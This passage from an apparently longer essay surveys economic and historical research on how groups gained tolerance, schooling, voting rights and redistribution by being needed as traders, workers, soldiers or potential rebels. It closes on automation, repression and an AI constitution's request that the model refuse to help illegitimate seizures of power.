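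Jha tested several other explanations. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no fewer riots than others, so simply being a port does not explain the effect. The 13 medieval ports that had silted up and lost their shipping were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports, so continuing sea trade does not explain it either. Towns on medieval inland routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, had more riots, as did towns where the two groups had competed for the patronage of Muslim rulers. To check whether Muslim traders had chosen towns that were already tolerant, Jha compared towns that had a natural harbour on the medieval coastline with those that did not. The results point the same way, but many are imprecise.

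The effect weakened after independence but did not disappear. Between 1950 and 1995, the medieval ports had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns, although most of the ports had had at least one by 1995. In 2002, riots in the inland city of Ahmadabad lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people. Surat, a medieval port less than 140 miles away with a similar share of Muslims, has a reputation for being peaceful.

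This looks like good evidence that tolerance can outlast the need that produced it. But people in the ports also came to depend on each other in new ways. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a large presence in Surat, specialise in trades that many Hindus traditionally avoided. One Bohra told a researcher that when his brother's hardware shop in Mombasa was doing badly, the brother asked the community's religious leader for permission to sell food instead, and the leader told him to stay in hardware. Bohras also share the benefits of their wealth by paying for clinics that treat their neighbours and by helping non-Bohras after disasters.

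A survey of 14,820 urban households in 2005 suggests that the pattern extends beyond one community. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18% of the population but close to 40% of small traders. Muslims there owned about as much as their non-Muslim neighbours, and were 7 percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to say their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict. So in many places, a new form of mutual dependence had replaced the original one.

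Another Bohra in Surat told Jha about trying to rent a flat in a mostly non-Muslim district. The residents asked whether he was Hindu or Muslim, and refused him when he said he was Muslim. When he added that he was a Bohra, they told him he was welcome. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how narrow this kind of tolerance can be. The residents still objected to Muslims in general but made an exception for a group with a good reputation.

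Trade protected minority traders much less when other people needed them but did not share in the profits. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa relied on family and community networks that outsiders could not join, so small groups kept most of the profit. Jha argues that some of these traders bought protection from local rulers, who then had a reason to allow an occasional attack to show that the protection was worth paying for. Even specialised skills protect a group only until others learn them, as Jewish moneylenders in Germany found after the Reformation.

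### Employers who wanted schools

Factory owners in the early Industrial Revolution needed workers, but most of those workers didn't need to read. In 1841 only 4.9% of men in England worked in jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent little on teaching the rest. Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that owners came to support mass schooling when they needed more skilled people to run their machines, a change of attitude they describe as "non-altruistic".

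In their model, output is A × K^α × H^(1 − α). K is machinery and other capital, H is the workers' total skill, A is the level of technology, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. The owners can buy more machines or pay a tax that funds schools. Schools become the better investment when the amount of capital for each unit of skill, K/H, rises above

α/((1 − α)γ)

where γ is the skill added by the first unit of spending on a child's schooling. If α is one third and γ is 0.1, the threshold is 5. Below it the owners want no public schools at all. Above it they want whatever tax makes total output largest, because they get a fixed share of it. Workers also get a fixed share, so they want the same tax.

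In the model, owners would never pay for schooling if it added nothing to what workers could do (γ = 0). Owners and workers would also stop agreeing on the school tax if machines could replace skill more easily than the model assumes. In that case, workers would want a higher tax than owners would.

James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that if a manufacturer set up schools, others would reap the benefit. Employers therefore wanted the state to pay. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of manufactures, and one juror reported that its rivals had good industrial education and England had none. In 1870, Parliament passed an Education Act that made the government responsible for ensuring elementary schooling for all. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and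 74% in 1900.

Much of the growth in schooling came too early for workers to have won it by voting. Working-class voters became the majority in all urban counties only in 1884, when more than half of children were already in primary school. In France, the proportion of children in school doubled in the two decades before 1848, when nearly all men gained the vote.

Galor and Moav also studied how members of parliament voted on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more employment in skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it. But voting mostly followed party lines, and much of the remaining variation came from members who abstained. By 1902 many workers could also vote, and according to the theory they wanted schools as much as their employers did. So the result links support for schools to skilled industry, but it can't show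 that members were listening to the employers.

Landowners had less to gain from schooling, because it improved farm work less. Galor, Moav and Vollrath found in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions* that spending on education was lower where fewer people owned the land. But schooling also had causes other than demand for skills. Prussia made it compulsory in the eighteenth century, before industrialising, and Galor and Moav list religion, social control, national unity and military efficiency among the early motives for schooling in Europe.

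Employers' need for skilled workers could benefit workers' children even if employers didn't care about them. Galor and Moav argue that schooling raised wages until workers could save and own property, which gradually eroded the division between the classes. If so, employers' need alone improved many lives, and some of the improvement lasted because workers gained assets of their own.

### Those outside the bargain

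Schooling benefited people whom employers needed, but trade can also harm someone who takes no part in it and has nothing to offer. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied such a case in 2013 using laboratory mice. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10. In a market, where a buyer and a seller had to agree on a deal that would kill the mouse, the figure was 75.9%. Prices also fell when more traders competed, which Falk and Szech took as further evidence that markets weaken moral restraint.

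Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The traders had decided over several rounds, while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. When Bartling and his co-authors had people decide alone repeatedly, those people's restraint weakened too, and the researchers concluded that the cause was repetition rather than the market. But real traders also make the same decision repeatedly, so their restraint could still weaken.

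Other evidence suggests that the effect of markets on outsiders depends on the traders and on where they live. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) offered a varied sample of Germans the chance to make trades that did real harm to others, and most refused. Many of those who took part made their decision depend on what other people did. That could protect outsiders or expose them to harm, since a seller who expects everyone else to sell can say that refusing would save nobody. *Markets and Morality* reports that in richer countries the effect on commitment to moral rules was the reverse of that in poorer ones, and that there was no significant effect on donations or on attitudes to other groups.

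Together with the evidence from the games and the ports, this is much better evidence that trade promotes fair dealing than that it promotes care. Taking part in markets seems to make people fairer to strangers, even in a single anonymous meeting where the stranger has no leverage. But the mice in these experiments had as little leverage as Hume's weak creatures, and their lives depended on scruples that trade had not strengthened.

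## Armies that needed the whole population

A conscript can't leave when he dislikes a ruler's terms, as a merchant can, but he still has some bargaining power because it is hard to force people to fight well. Officers can march a man to the front, but they can't watch everyone during a battle, and a soldier with nothing to gain may hide or surrender. A ruler who depends on millions of soldiers therefore has a reason to make them want to win. Obinger (2020), in *Conscription, the Military, and Welfare State Development*, calls the draft a "blood tax" and describes growing pressure after wars to compensate people for it with civic and social rights.

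Harari argues that rulers also need healthy soldiers, but a ruler can improve his recruits' health without asking what they want. In 1828 a Prussian general complained to his king that child labour in the Rhineland's textile mills was leaving the army with fewer healthy recruits, and his report prompted Germany's first labour protection law. The need for willing soldiers gives a ruler a reason to offer political rights too, unless money or fear would motivate them equally well.

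### The military participation ratio

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the standard measure for this idea, the military participation ratio, which is the share of a population that a society uses for war. A country of 10 million people with 50,000 professional soldiers has a ratio of 0.5%. If a draft expands its army to a million, the ratio rises to 10%. Andreski predicted that societies with a higher ratio would be less unequal. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought military organisation shapes society mainly by determining who can use violence.

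The opposite case is a society in which a few specialists do all the fighting. *The economics of early social stratification* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2009) models a warrior class that has weapons only its members can handle and still needs the peasants, but only as farmers. The more it costs to raise and equip a warrior, the fewer warriors there are and the richer they are compared with the peasants.

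For most of history, no state could have kept an army of millions in the field, because armies lived off the land they crossed and one that large would soon have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue that railways removed this limit, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. In their data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, the average wartime army had about 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population in uniform stayed below 2% for three centuries, then doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth, when the highest share was 16%.

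Onorato and colleagues found no significant jump in army size after 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population mobilised was about 2 percentage points higher. Countries with more track also mobilised more people. After 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles appeared, mobilisation fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. The evidence for this fall is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970. If the dates are right, rulers needed mass armies for only about a century.

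### Why rulers might give up power and not just money

Pensions alone might not buy rulers willing service, because soldiers may not believe that the payments will continue once the danger has passed (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008, *War and Endogenous Democracy*).

Suppose a ruling class has an income of 100 a year and promises its soldiers pensions costing 8 a year. As long as it pays, the soldiers fight hard and win. If it stops, they won't fight, and the rulers permanently lose part of their income in the next war. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 92/(1 − 0.9), or 920, to the rulers. The table shows the value of breaking it. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simpler than Ticchi and Vindigni's.

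| Share of income lost in a defeat | Value of breaking the promise when the chance of war is 10% a year | Value when the chance is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 976 | 992 |
| 30% | 858 | 954 |
| 60% | 716 | 908 |

If a defeat would cost only 5%, the rulers do better to lose than to pay the soldiers, so they offer nothing. If it would cost 60%, they keep paying even when war is unlikely, so the soldiers can trust them and the rulers don't need to share power. At 30%, they would pay while war was likely and stop during a long peace. Soldiers who foresee this will want the vote, which is harder to take back and would let them set the taxes themselves.

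Rulers who promise the vote during a war can break that promise afterwards. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that rulers keep it because another war is more likely soon after the last one, and soldiers who had been cheated would not fight in it.

They use the model to explain why Germany and Britain developed differently. Prussia had enemies on several sides and few natural borders. It abolished serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon beat its army, and Germany introduced sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions in the 1880s. But Prussia, which dominated Germany, kept a voting system that favoured the rich until the end of the First World War. Britain, an island, faced a more moderate threat. In 1918 its parliament extended the vote to all men and many women, which raised the electorate from 8 million to 21 million.

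The explanation is neat, but Ticchi and Vindigni judge the size of each threat from geography instead of measuring it. France shared a border with Germany, yet it had given nearly all men the vote in 1848. The model also implies that pensions should have been enough for Germany in 1917, when the threat was near its greatest, but the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's voting system that year.

### Conscripting wealth

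War also changed who paid for the state. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the rich, to share the burden of war more fairly. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Congress had cut it to 25% by 1925, but raised it to 94% during the Second World War.

One country's tax rates can't show whether mobilisation was the cause. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) used two centuries of data on inheritance taxes to test two explanations for why the rich paid more, that the poor had gained the vote and that the state had mobilised the poor for war. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in taxes in countries that mobilised with the change over the same years in countries that did not. This rules out explanations based on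 fixed differences between countries or on trends they all shared. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation mattered and little evidence that the vote did.

This supports the general idea that people win concessions when they are needed, but it poses a problem for Ticchi and Vindigni's model. They assume that soldiers value the vote because poor voters will always tax the rich heavily. If the vote alone did little to raise inheritance taxes, it was a weaker guarantee of redistribution than they assume.

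Mobilisation didn't always make the rich pay either. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The effect also wore off. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, supporters of progressive taxes were on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. The top US tax rate fell from 91% in 1963 to 28% by 1988.

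### Black Americans from the Civil War to 1948

About 180,000 Black soldiers, roughly a tenth of the Union army, served in the American Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". Republicans made the same argument for the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1869 to stop states from denying men the vote because of their race.

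Southern states later took the vote back from Black men through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. By then the Union no longer needed Black soldiers to survive. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The vote was therefore much easier to withdraw than it is in Ticchi and Vindigni's model.

In *The Unsteady March* (1999), the political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue that Black Americans made substantial progress towards equality only when three conditions held together:

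- a large war required the government to mobilise Black Americans as soldiers and workers;
- the nature of the enemy led American leaders to justify the war in terms of equality and democracy;
- a protest movement was strong enough to make those leaders act on what they said.

The First World War met these conditions only in part. President Woodrow Wilson said the war would make the world safe for democracy, and more than 350,000 Black Americans served. But the army put most of them in labour units, and the United States was in the war for only 19 months. In 1918 the Black leader W. E. B. Du Bois urged his readers to forget their special grievances until the war ended. In the summer and autumn of 1919, white mobs attacked Black people in more than two dozen places. The Chicago riot killed 38 people, 23 of them Black. Mobs also lynched Black veterans, some of them in uniform.

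Service may have brought the soldiers so little because they had already fought and the army was sending them home, so they had nothing left to withhold. Repeated-game theory predicts that the government would neglect them in that position, but it does not explain why mobs attacked them. Many white Southerners feared that men who had fought for their country would come home expecting equality, so military service itself made the veterans targets.

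Black leaders bargained differently in the Second World War. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring 100,000 marchers to Washington. Six days before the march was due, President Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industries, and Randolph called it off. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas Democrats could not hold whites-only primaries. A *New York Times* reporter whom Ticchi and Vindigni cite attributed the ruling to the shared sacrifices of wartime.

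In March 1948, with Congress about to bring back the draft, Randolph told senators that he would urge young men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. President Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July. He also needed Black votes in northern cities to win that autumn's election, so it is hard to say how much Randolph's threat mattered. The army integrated slowly until the Korean War, when commanders short of men began putting Black soldiers into white units.

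In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, Levy (2012) calls a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rewards "convertibility", and argues that it is weaker when an army selects people by race. This would help explain why activists fought for Black Americans' right to serve in combat, since cooks and dockers were also necessary but their work brought them less honour.

### Votes for women

Few women fought in the First World War, but governments needed them in factories, in hospitals and on farms. In September 1918 President Wilson urged the Senate to pass a constitutional amendment giving women the vote. He said the war could not have been fought without their services, and asked whether the country would share only the suffering with them and not the rights. Some suffragists had threatened to do less for the war effort if they did not get the vote. The amendment still fell two votes short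 in the Senate the next day. The Senate passed it in June 1919, seven months after the fighting stopped, and the states ratified it in 1920.

Other explanations focus on parties and campaigners. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians gave women the vote when they faced strong competition and expected to gain from women's support, and that a broad suffrage movement helped persuade them. Eleven American states had given women the vote by the end of 1914, when the United States was at peace. New York followed in 1917, after decades of campaigning, and its members of Congress then faced women voters at the next election. In these states, women's votes gave them leverage that did not depend on munitions work.

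Comparing countries also weakens the case that war work won women the vote. Norway, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands are on Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after a major war, but all four stayed neutral in the First World War. French women worked in munitions factories throughout the war but did not get the vote until 1944. The lower house of the French parliament approved votes for women in 1919, but the Senate blocked the bill, partly because the Radical party feared that women would vote as their priests told them. Party interest explains the French delay much better than the country's need for women's work does.

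Britain's law of 1918 is just as hard to explain as a reward for service. It limited women's vote to those over 30 who met a property qualification or were married to men who did. Most women in the munitions factories were younger than that, and women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. The war probably helped by giving politicians who had opposed women's suffrage a respectable reason to change their minds, but it seems to have affected when women got the vote more than whether they did.

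### Conscripts without rights and rights without conscripts

The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people during the Second World War, and they won no political freedom by fighting. In 1944 Stalin deported the entire Chechen people to Central Asia, and the army discharged Chechen soldiers and sent them into exile too. The state had other ways to make people fight, including penal battalions, and the German invasion also gave them a strong reason to fight. Levy notes that in many autocracies soldiers receive direct advantages but no wider social contract. A high participation ratio therefore seems to bring rights only where rulers can't get the same effort by conceding less.

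Rights have also spread without mass war. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it was not fighting a war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute those reforms to the threat of revolution and to conflict within the elite. They also suggest that Latin America was slow to democratise because it had few mass wars. But Costa Rica's 1949 constitution gave women the vote and abolished the army, so the vote could hardly have been a reward for military service.

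### Drones and the demand for soldiers

Automated weapons have not yet ended the need for soldiers. By 2025, drones were causing most of the casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine, but both armies were still short of men. Ukraine had lowered its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Russia attracted volunteers with large signing bonuses, which bought their service without giving them any more say in government. Denmark extended its draft to women in 2025, and that December Germany's parliament approved a new system of military service to help enlarge the army from about 180,000 to 260,000. Armies still need people to operate, supply and repair drones, and others to hold ground.

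Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also thinks drones are unlikely to replace people entirely in the near term. But he expects them to make governments less dependent on human soldiers, and argues that once machines do most of the fighting, governments will no longer need to offer the vote in exchange for conscription. Ticchi and Vindigni's model partly supports this argument, because in it rulers have no military reason to offer pensions or votes if soldiers' effort no longer affects who wins. The model doesn't predict that rulers would take existing votes away, because it treats democracy as permanent once granted.

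The decline of mass armies since about 1970 is a partial test of the theory. Taxes on the rich fell, as it predicts, but established Western democracies did not take the vote away from the people they no longer drafted. Those people still worked and paid taxes, though, and could still strike or protest. An army of machines could also make protest less effective. Andreski warned in 1954 that the growing advantage of organised armed forces over unarmed people would make it fairly easy to keep the whole world's population down.

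## The threat of revolt and the spread of the vote

A crowd can frighten a ruler who doesn't need its members as soldiers, customers or skilled workers, because their leverage comes from the harm they could do. Hobbes thought this kind of danger made people roughly equal. If the threat of revolt also won people the vote, then people whom nobody needed could still get better treatment, as long as they could do harm when treated badly.

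### Why a promise was not enough

During the nineteenth century, the rich in most Western countries gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. Their theory has to explain why a frightened elite gave up power when handing out money would have cost it less.

In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years a revolution would destroy so much that the poor would gain nothing, but now and then a war or a slump makes it worth trying. When that happens, the elite decide whether to extend the vote. If they don't, they decide how much to tax themselves to benefit the poor, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. Once the danger has passed, nothing obliges the elite to keep paying, and the poor know this. Extending the vote solves this problem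 because it lets the poor majority set taxes in quiet years too.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the elite take 60 and the workers 40. The elite can transfer at most 20 a year, because they would hide their wealth from any higher tax. After a revolution the elite would have nothing and the workers would have 50 a year, because the fighting would destroy much of the economy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a revolution is worth 500 to the workers. The vote is worth 600 to them, because they would use it to take the full transfer every year.

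Suppose workers receive a transfer of 20 in each year when they have a chance to revolt. If that chance comes only one year in 20, their total is 429, so they revolt. If it comes every other year, their total rises to 510, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

The elite might also send in the army. The 2000 model leaves this out, but in a later book Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody would believe their promises. Suppose repression costs the elite 20 each time they use it, and they lose everything if it fails. The table shows what each choice is worth to them when a crisis begins.

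| What the elite do in each crisis | Crises one year in 20 | Crises every other year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the workers just enough to prevent a revolt | 0, because no affordable payment is enough | 500 |
| Extend the vote | 400 | 400 |
| Repress, with a 10% chance of failure | 492 | 304 |
| Repress, with a 30% chance of failure | 352 | 146 |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an elite extends the vote when crises are rare and its army is unreliable. If the army is more reliable, the elite uses it against the workers. If crises are frequent, the elite pays the workers instead, and they can trust the payments to continue because another crisis will come soon. Better-organised workers can threaten revolt more often, so they may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got a welfare state decades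 before full democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni's model of soldiers' pensions relies on the same logic.

The formal result is more complicated than the example. If crises came one year in ten, and workers expected to get the vote in the next one, taking 20 now and waiting would be worth 515 to them, more than a revolution would be worth. The elite would be tempted to put off reform each time, and the workers would have to guess how long that could go on. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction to their paper's main proposition in 2018.

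The theory also assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Southern states in America also took the vote away from Black men.

### Riots and reform in Britain

In November 1830 the new British prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was to prevent the necessity of revolution. His Reform Act passed in 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey in support of their theory, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him and made errors in presenting the evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson also point to the Reform Act of 1867, which followed riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. They don't apply the theory to women's suffrage, because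 the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute that reform mostly to changing values.

Reform often followed unrest, but both could have had the same cause. To test whether unrest itself led to reform, Aidt and Franck studied the Swing riots in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In these riots, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. The riots began in the Kent village of Sevenoaks in August 1830 and peaked that November. They fell between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted how many took place within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared those counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

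The reformers' share was 0.47 percentage points higher for each extra riot nearby, after controlling for earlier support and local conditions. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies an increase of about 4.5 points. The reformers' share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would account for about a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck put it at about half. Their other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. Because the riots spread along the roads, one of these methods used walking time from Sevenoaks to predict the number of riots in each place.

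Two checks support the idea that voters were reacting to violence they had seen for themselves. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect, and the places that later had riots had not favoured reformers unusually strongly in the 1830 election.

But the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Whig government used troops to put down their riots, with tacit support from the Tories, and the Act raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't easily explain such a small extension, because in it a reform works as a promise to the poor only if it makes them a majority of voters. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, the labourers' threat of revolt won the vote for people who might otherwise have led them.

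Fear also seems to have mattered less inside parliament. The reform bill passed a crucial vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with events in the places they represented. Violent unrest in towns had some influence and rural unrest had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than either, and members were also more likely to support the bill if their counties would gain seats. Because the bill passed by one vote, any of these influences could have decided the result. A petition can be an implied threat, but people can also use one simply to tell a politician what they want.

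### Evidence from Europe and Russia

A revolution in a neighbouring country can alarm a government even when its own people are quiet. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used such events to measure the threat of revolution in European countries between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence that the threat led to wider voting rights, and some evidence that war did too. But news of a revolution can inspire reformers as well as frighten rulers, and it is hard to separate the two effects with this method. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, add evidence from Africa and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically led rulers to reform before a revolution could happen.

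Researchers have tested the theory's strangest prediction in Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II set up elected local assemblies in which nobles, townspeople and peasants each had their own share of the seats. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) compares the peasants' share in each district with how often peasants there had rebelled in the previous decade. Because records of unrest are unreliable, the paper also uses each district's history of serfdom to predict its level of unrest.

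Peasants got less representation where they had rebelled more often, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. In that model, frequent unrest makes promises of future transfers believable, so rulers have less need to share power. The result contradicts many other theories, but the later pattern of redistribution did not fit the model's account of why promises fail. Officials may simply have been unwilling to give seats to the peasants who had caused them the most trouble, which would also explain the result.

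In all these accounts, rulers choose reform deliberately. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every case of democratisation from 1800 to 2015 and found that some fit this description, such as Denmark in 1848, where King Frederick VII accepted a constitution. Most did not, and rulers often lost control through their own errors. For example, a ruler who overestimates a crowd's strength may concede far more than necessary.

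### Reform for the elite's own benefit

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that elites widened the vote because doing so gave them better government. A politician with few voters to win over can succeed by promising favours to just over half of them. As the electorate grows, the same budget pays for smaller favours to each voter, so politicians do better by promising things that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

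Suppose the government can spend 10 for each existing voter, and that spending it all on sewers would be worth 15 to every voter. A politician can defeat a rival who promises sewers by offering favours worth nearly 20 each to just over half the voters and nothing to the rest. Elections therefore produce favours, which are worth only 10 to the average voter. If the number of voters doubles, the budget falls to 5 per voter, and a politician who offers favours to just over half of them can give each only about 10. Sewers are still worth 15 to everyone, so the politician who promises them wins, and the original voters are better off for having shared the vote.

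This fits Britain's fast-growing towns, where the rich had good reason to fear cholera, but it fits less well with what many members of parliament said in the 1860s. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who opposed reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Acemoglu and Robinson note that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, which suggests that his worry was justified. They count the growth of state schooling after 1867 as another result of extending the vote, although Galor and Moav attribute much of it to employers.

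In Lizzeri and Persico's account, people without the vote have no leverage, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to care about them. They gain the vote because their votes would change how politicians compete. The account is therefore an alternative to the threat of revolt as an explanation, but it is compatible with the broader idea that people gained rights by being useful.

### Democracy when labour loses its value

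States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common among them for about 200. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before the trend reversed. Such a short record can't show that democracy will last, so any forecast depends largely on why it spread when it did.

The growth of industry may have made the vote harder to refuse and less frightening to grant. Protesters could gather more easily in cities than in scattered villages, and a strike in one industry could stop others. Factory owners also had less to fear from poor voters than landlords did. A new government can divide an estate among its tenants, but it can't divide a car factory in the same way, and the factory's owner can threaten to build the next one abroad.

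If machines did nearly all the work, strikes would put little pressure on owners. Most people might live on state payments while a few owned the machines, and seizing those machines would no longer disrupt anyone's job. The rich would then have more reason to fear voters, but could refuse their demands at less risk, particularly if machines could also control crowds. This argument assumes that ownership stays concentrated, since people would have less reason to seize the machines if most of them held a share.

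### Automation and Repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models this worry. In the model, capital owners decide which tasks to automate, and workers live on wages. The workers can revolt, and if they succeed, they take the capital.

A revolt is a coordination game, because joining one pays only if enough others join. Each worker who has the chance to revolt gets a slightly inaccurate impression of how strong the regime is, and has to guess what the others will do from their own similar impressions. A worker who stays at home keeps the wage w. Joining gives up the wage and has a further cost c, but brings a benefit b if the revolt succeeds. The workers join only if the regime looks weak enough, and the worker who is exactly undecided thinks every level of turnout equally likely. From this, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the chance that the regime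 survives:

(w + c)/b

Higher wages protect the regime because workers have more to lose. The benefit b rises with the income from capital, so revolt is more tempting when owners are richer. If c is zero, the regime's chance of survival is total wages divided by β times total capital income, where β measures how attractive revolt is. If β is 2, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation reverses those incomes, the chance falls to 33%.

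Each firm ignores this danger because its own machines barely affect it. Even a state run only for the owners would take it into account. If limiting automation were its only option, it would choose the level that maximized total wages. Automation beyond that level would raise the owners' income, but the added risk of losing that income would outweigh the gain. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use the invention so that he could keep feeding the poor.

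The state in the model has two other ways to prevent revolt. It can tax incomes to fund public services, which workers lose if they revolt, or it can pay for repression. As automation lowers wages, the state must spend more on services to keep workers from revolting. Repression takes a fixed share of output, because the state needs an army and police whatever the level of wages.

The next table holds output at 100 and β at 4. Each unit spent on services is worth 3 to workers, and repression costs 40 and fails 5% of the time. The figures use the model's formulas but take the workers' share as given, whereas in the model the state also chooses how much to automate.

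| Workers' share of output before tax | Best tax rate for the owners | Chance that redistribution prevents a successful revolt | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 94% | 23 | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 63% | 22 | 19 |
| 20% | 46% | 47% | 20 | 38 |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19 | 57 |

While workers earn a large share of income, the owners prefer redistribution to repression. They switch to repression when that share falls somewhere below 40%, even though they are by then much richer and could more easily afford to redistribute. Repression also removes their reason to limit automation, so they automate further, beyond the point at which output is highest.

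As capital accumulates, the economy can follow one of three paths. It may always redistribute, always repress, or begin with redistribution and switch. In the long run, repression wins if

β > α/(4(1 − χ)(1 − R))

where α is what a unit of public services is worth to workers, χ is the chance that repression fails, and R is the share of output it costs. With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is about 1.3, far below a β of 4. Redistribution would last only if repression cost about 80% of output.

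Redistribution does better when repression is expensive or unreliable, when workers value public services highly, and when the threat of revolt is weak enough to deal with cheaply. But the model excludes threats so weak that redistribution would end them completely. For the threats it includes, redistribution can last only if repression would leave the owners with less than half of output on average, which is a demanding condition. AI surveillance would make this condition harder to meet by lowering R.

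Acemoglu and colleagues also try a version of the model in which firms can invent new jobs for people, and the economy still ends in repression under the same conditions. In another version, the country starts as a democracy and, as capital accumulates, its owners come to support a coup, which Ticchi and Vindigni's model rules out.

History is more varied than the model. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state repressed them, but after American coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 the authorities compensated the miners. Brazil responded to land protests in the 1990s with some repression and some compensation. The model also treats the owners as one group with one interest, and repression as something they can simply buy.

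### Soldiers, officials and machines that refuse

Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and some have refused. In 1986 many Philippine soldiers refused to attack the crowds protesting against President Ferdinand Marcos, and he fled the country. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. After right-wing troops seized Berlin in 1920, civil servants refused to work for the new government, which fell in less than a week because of their refusal and a general strike.

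Refusing orders is a coordination game too. A soldier who disobeys alone faces a court martial, but if his whole regiment joins him, the government that would have punished him may fall. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and sent his troops in, and he went to prison.

A ruler whose machines could police the streets would need far fewer people to obey, but the machines might also refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. The constitution says that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by making those others unnecessary. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a plan requires, and to refuse to help,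 even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it is being gained through a fair process, whether it remains subject to real checks, and whether those seeking it are acting openly.

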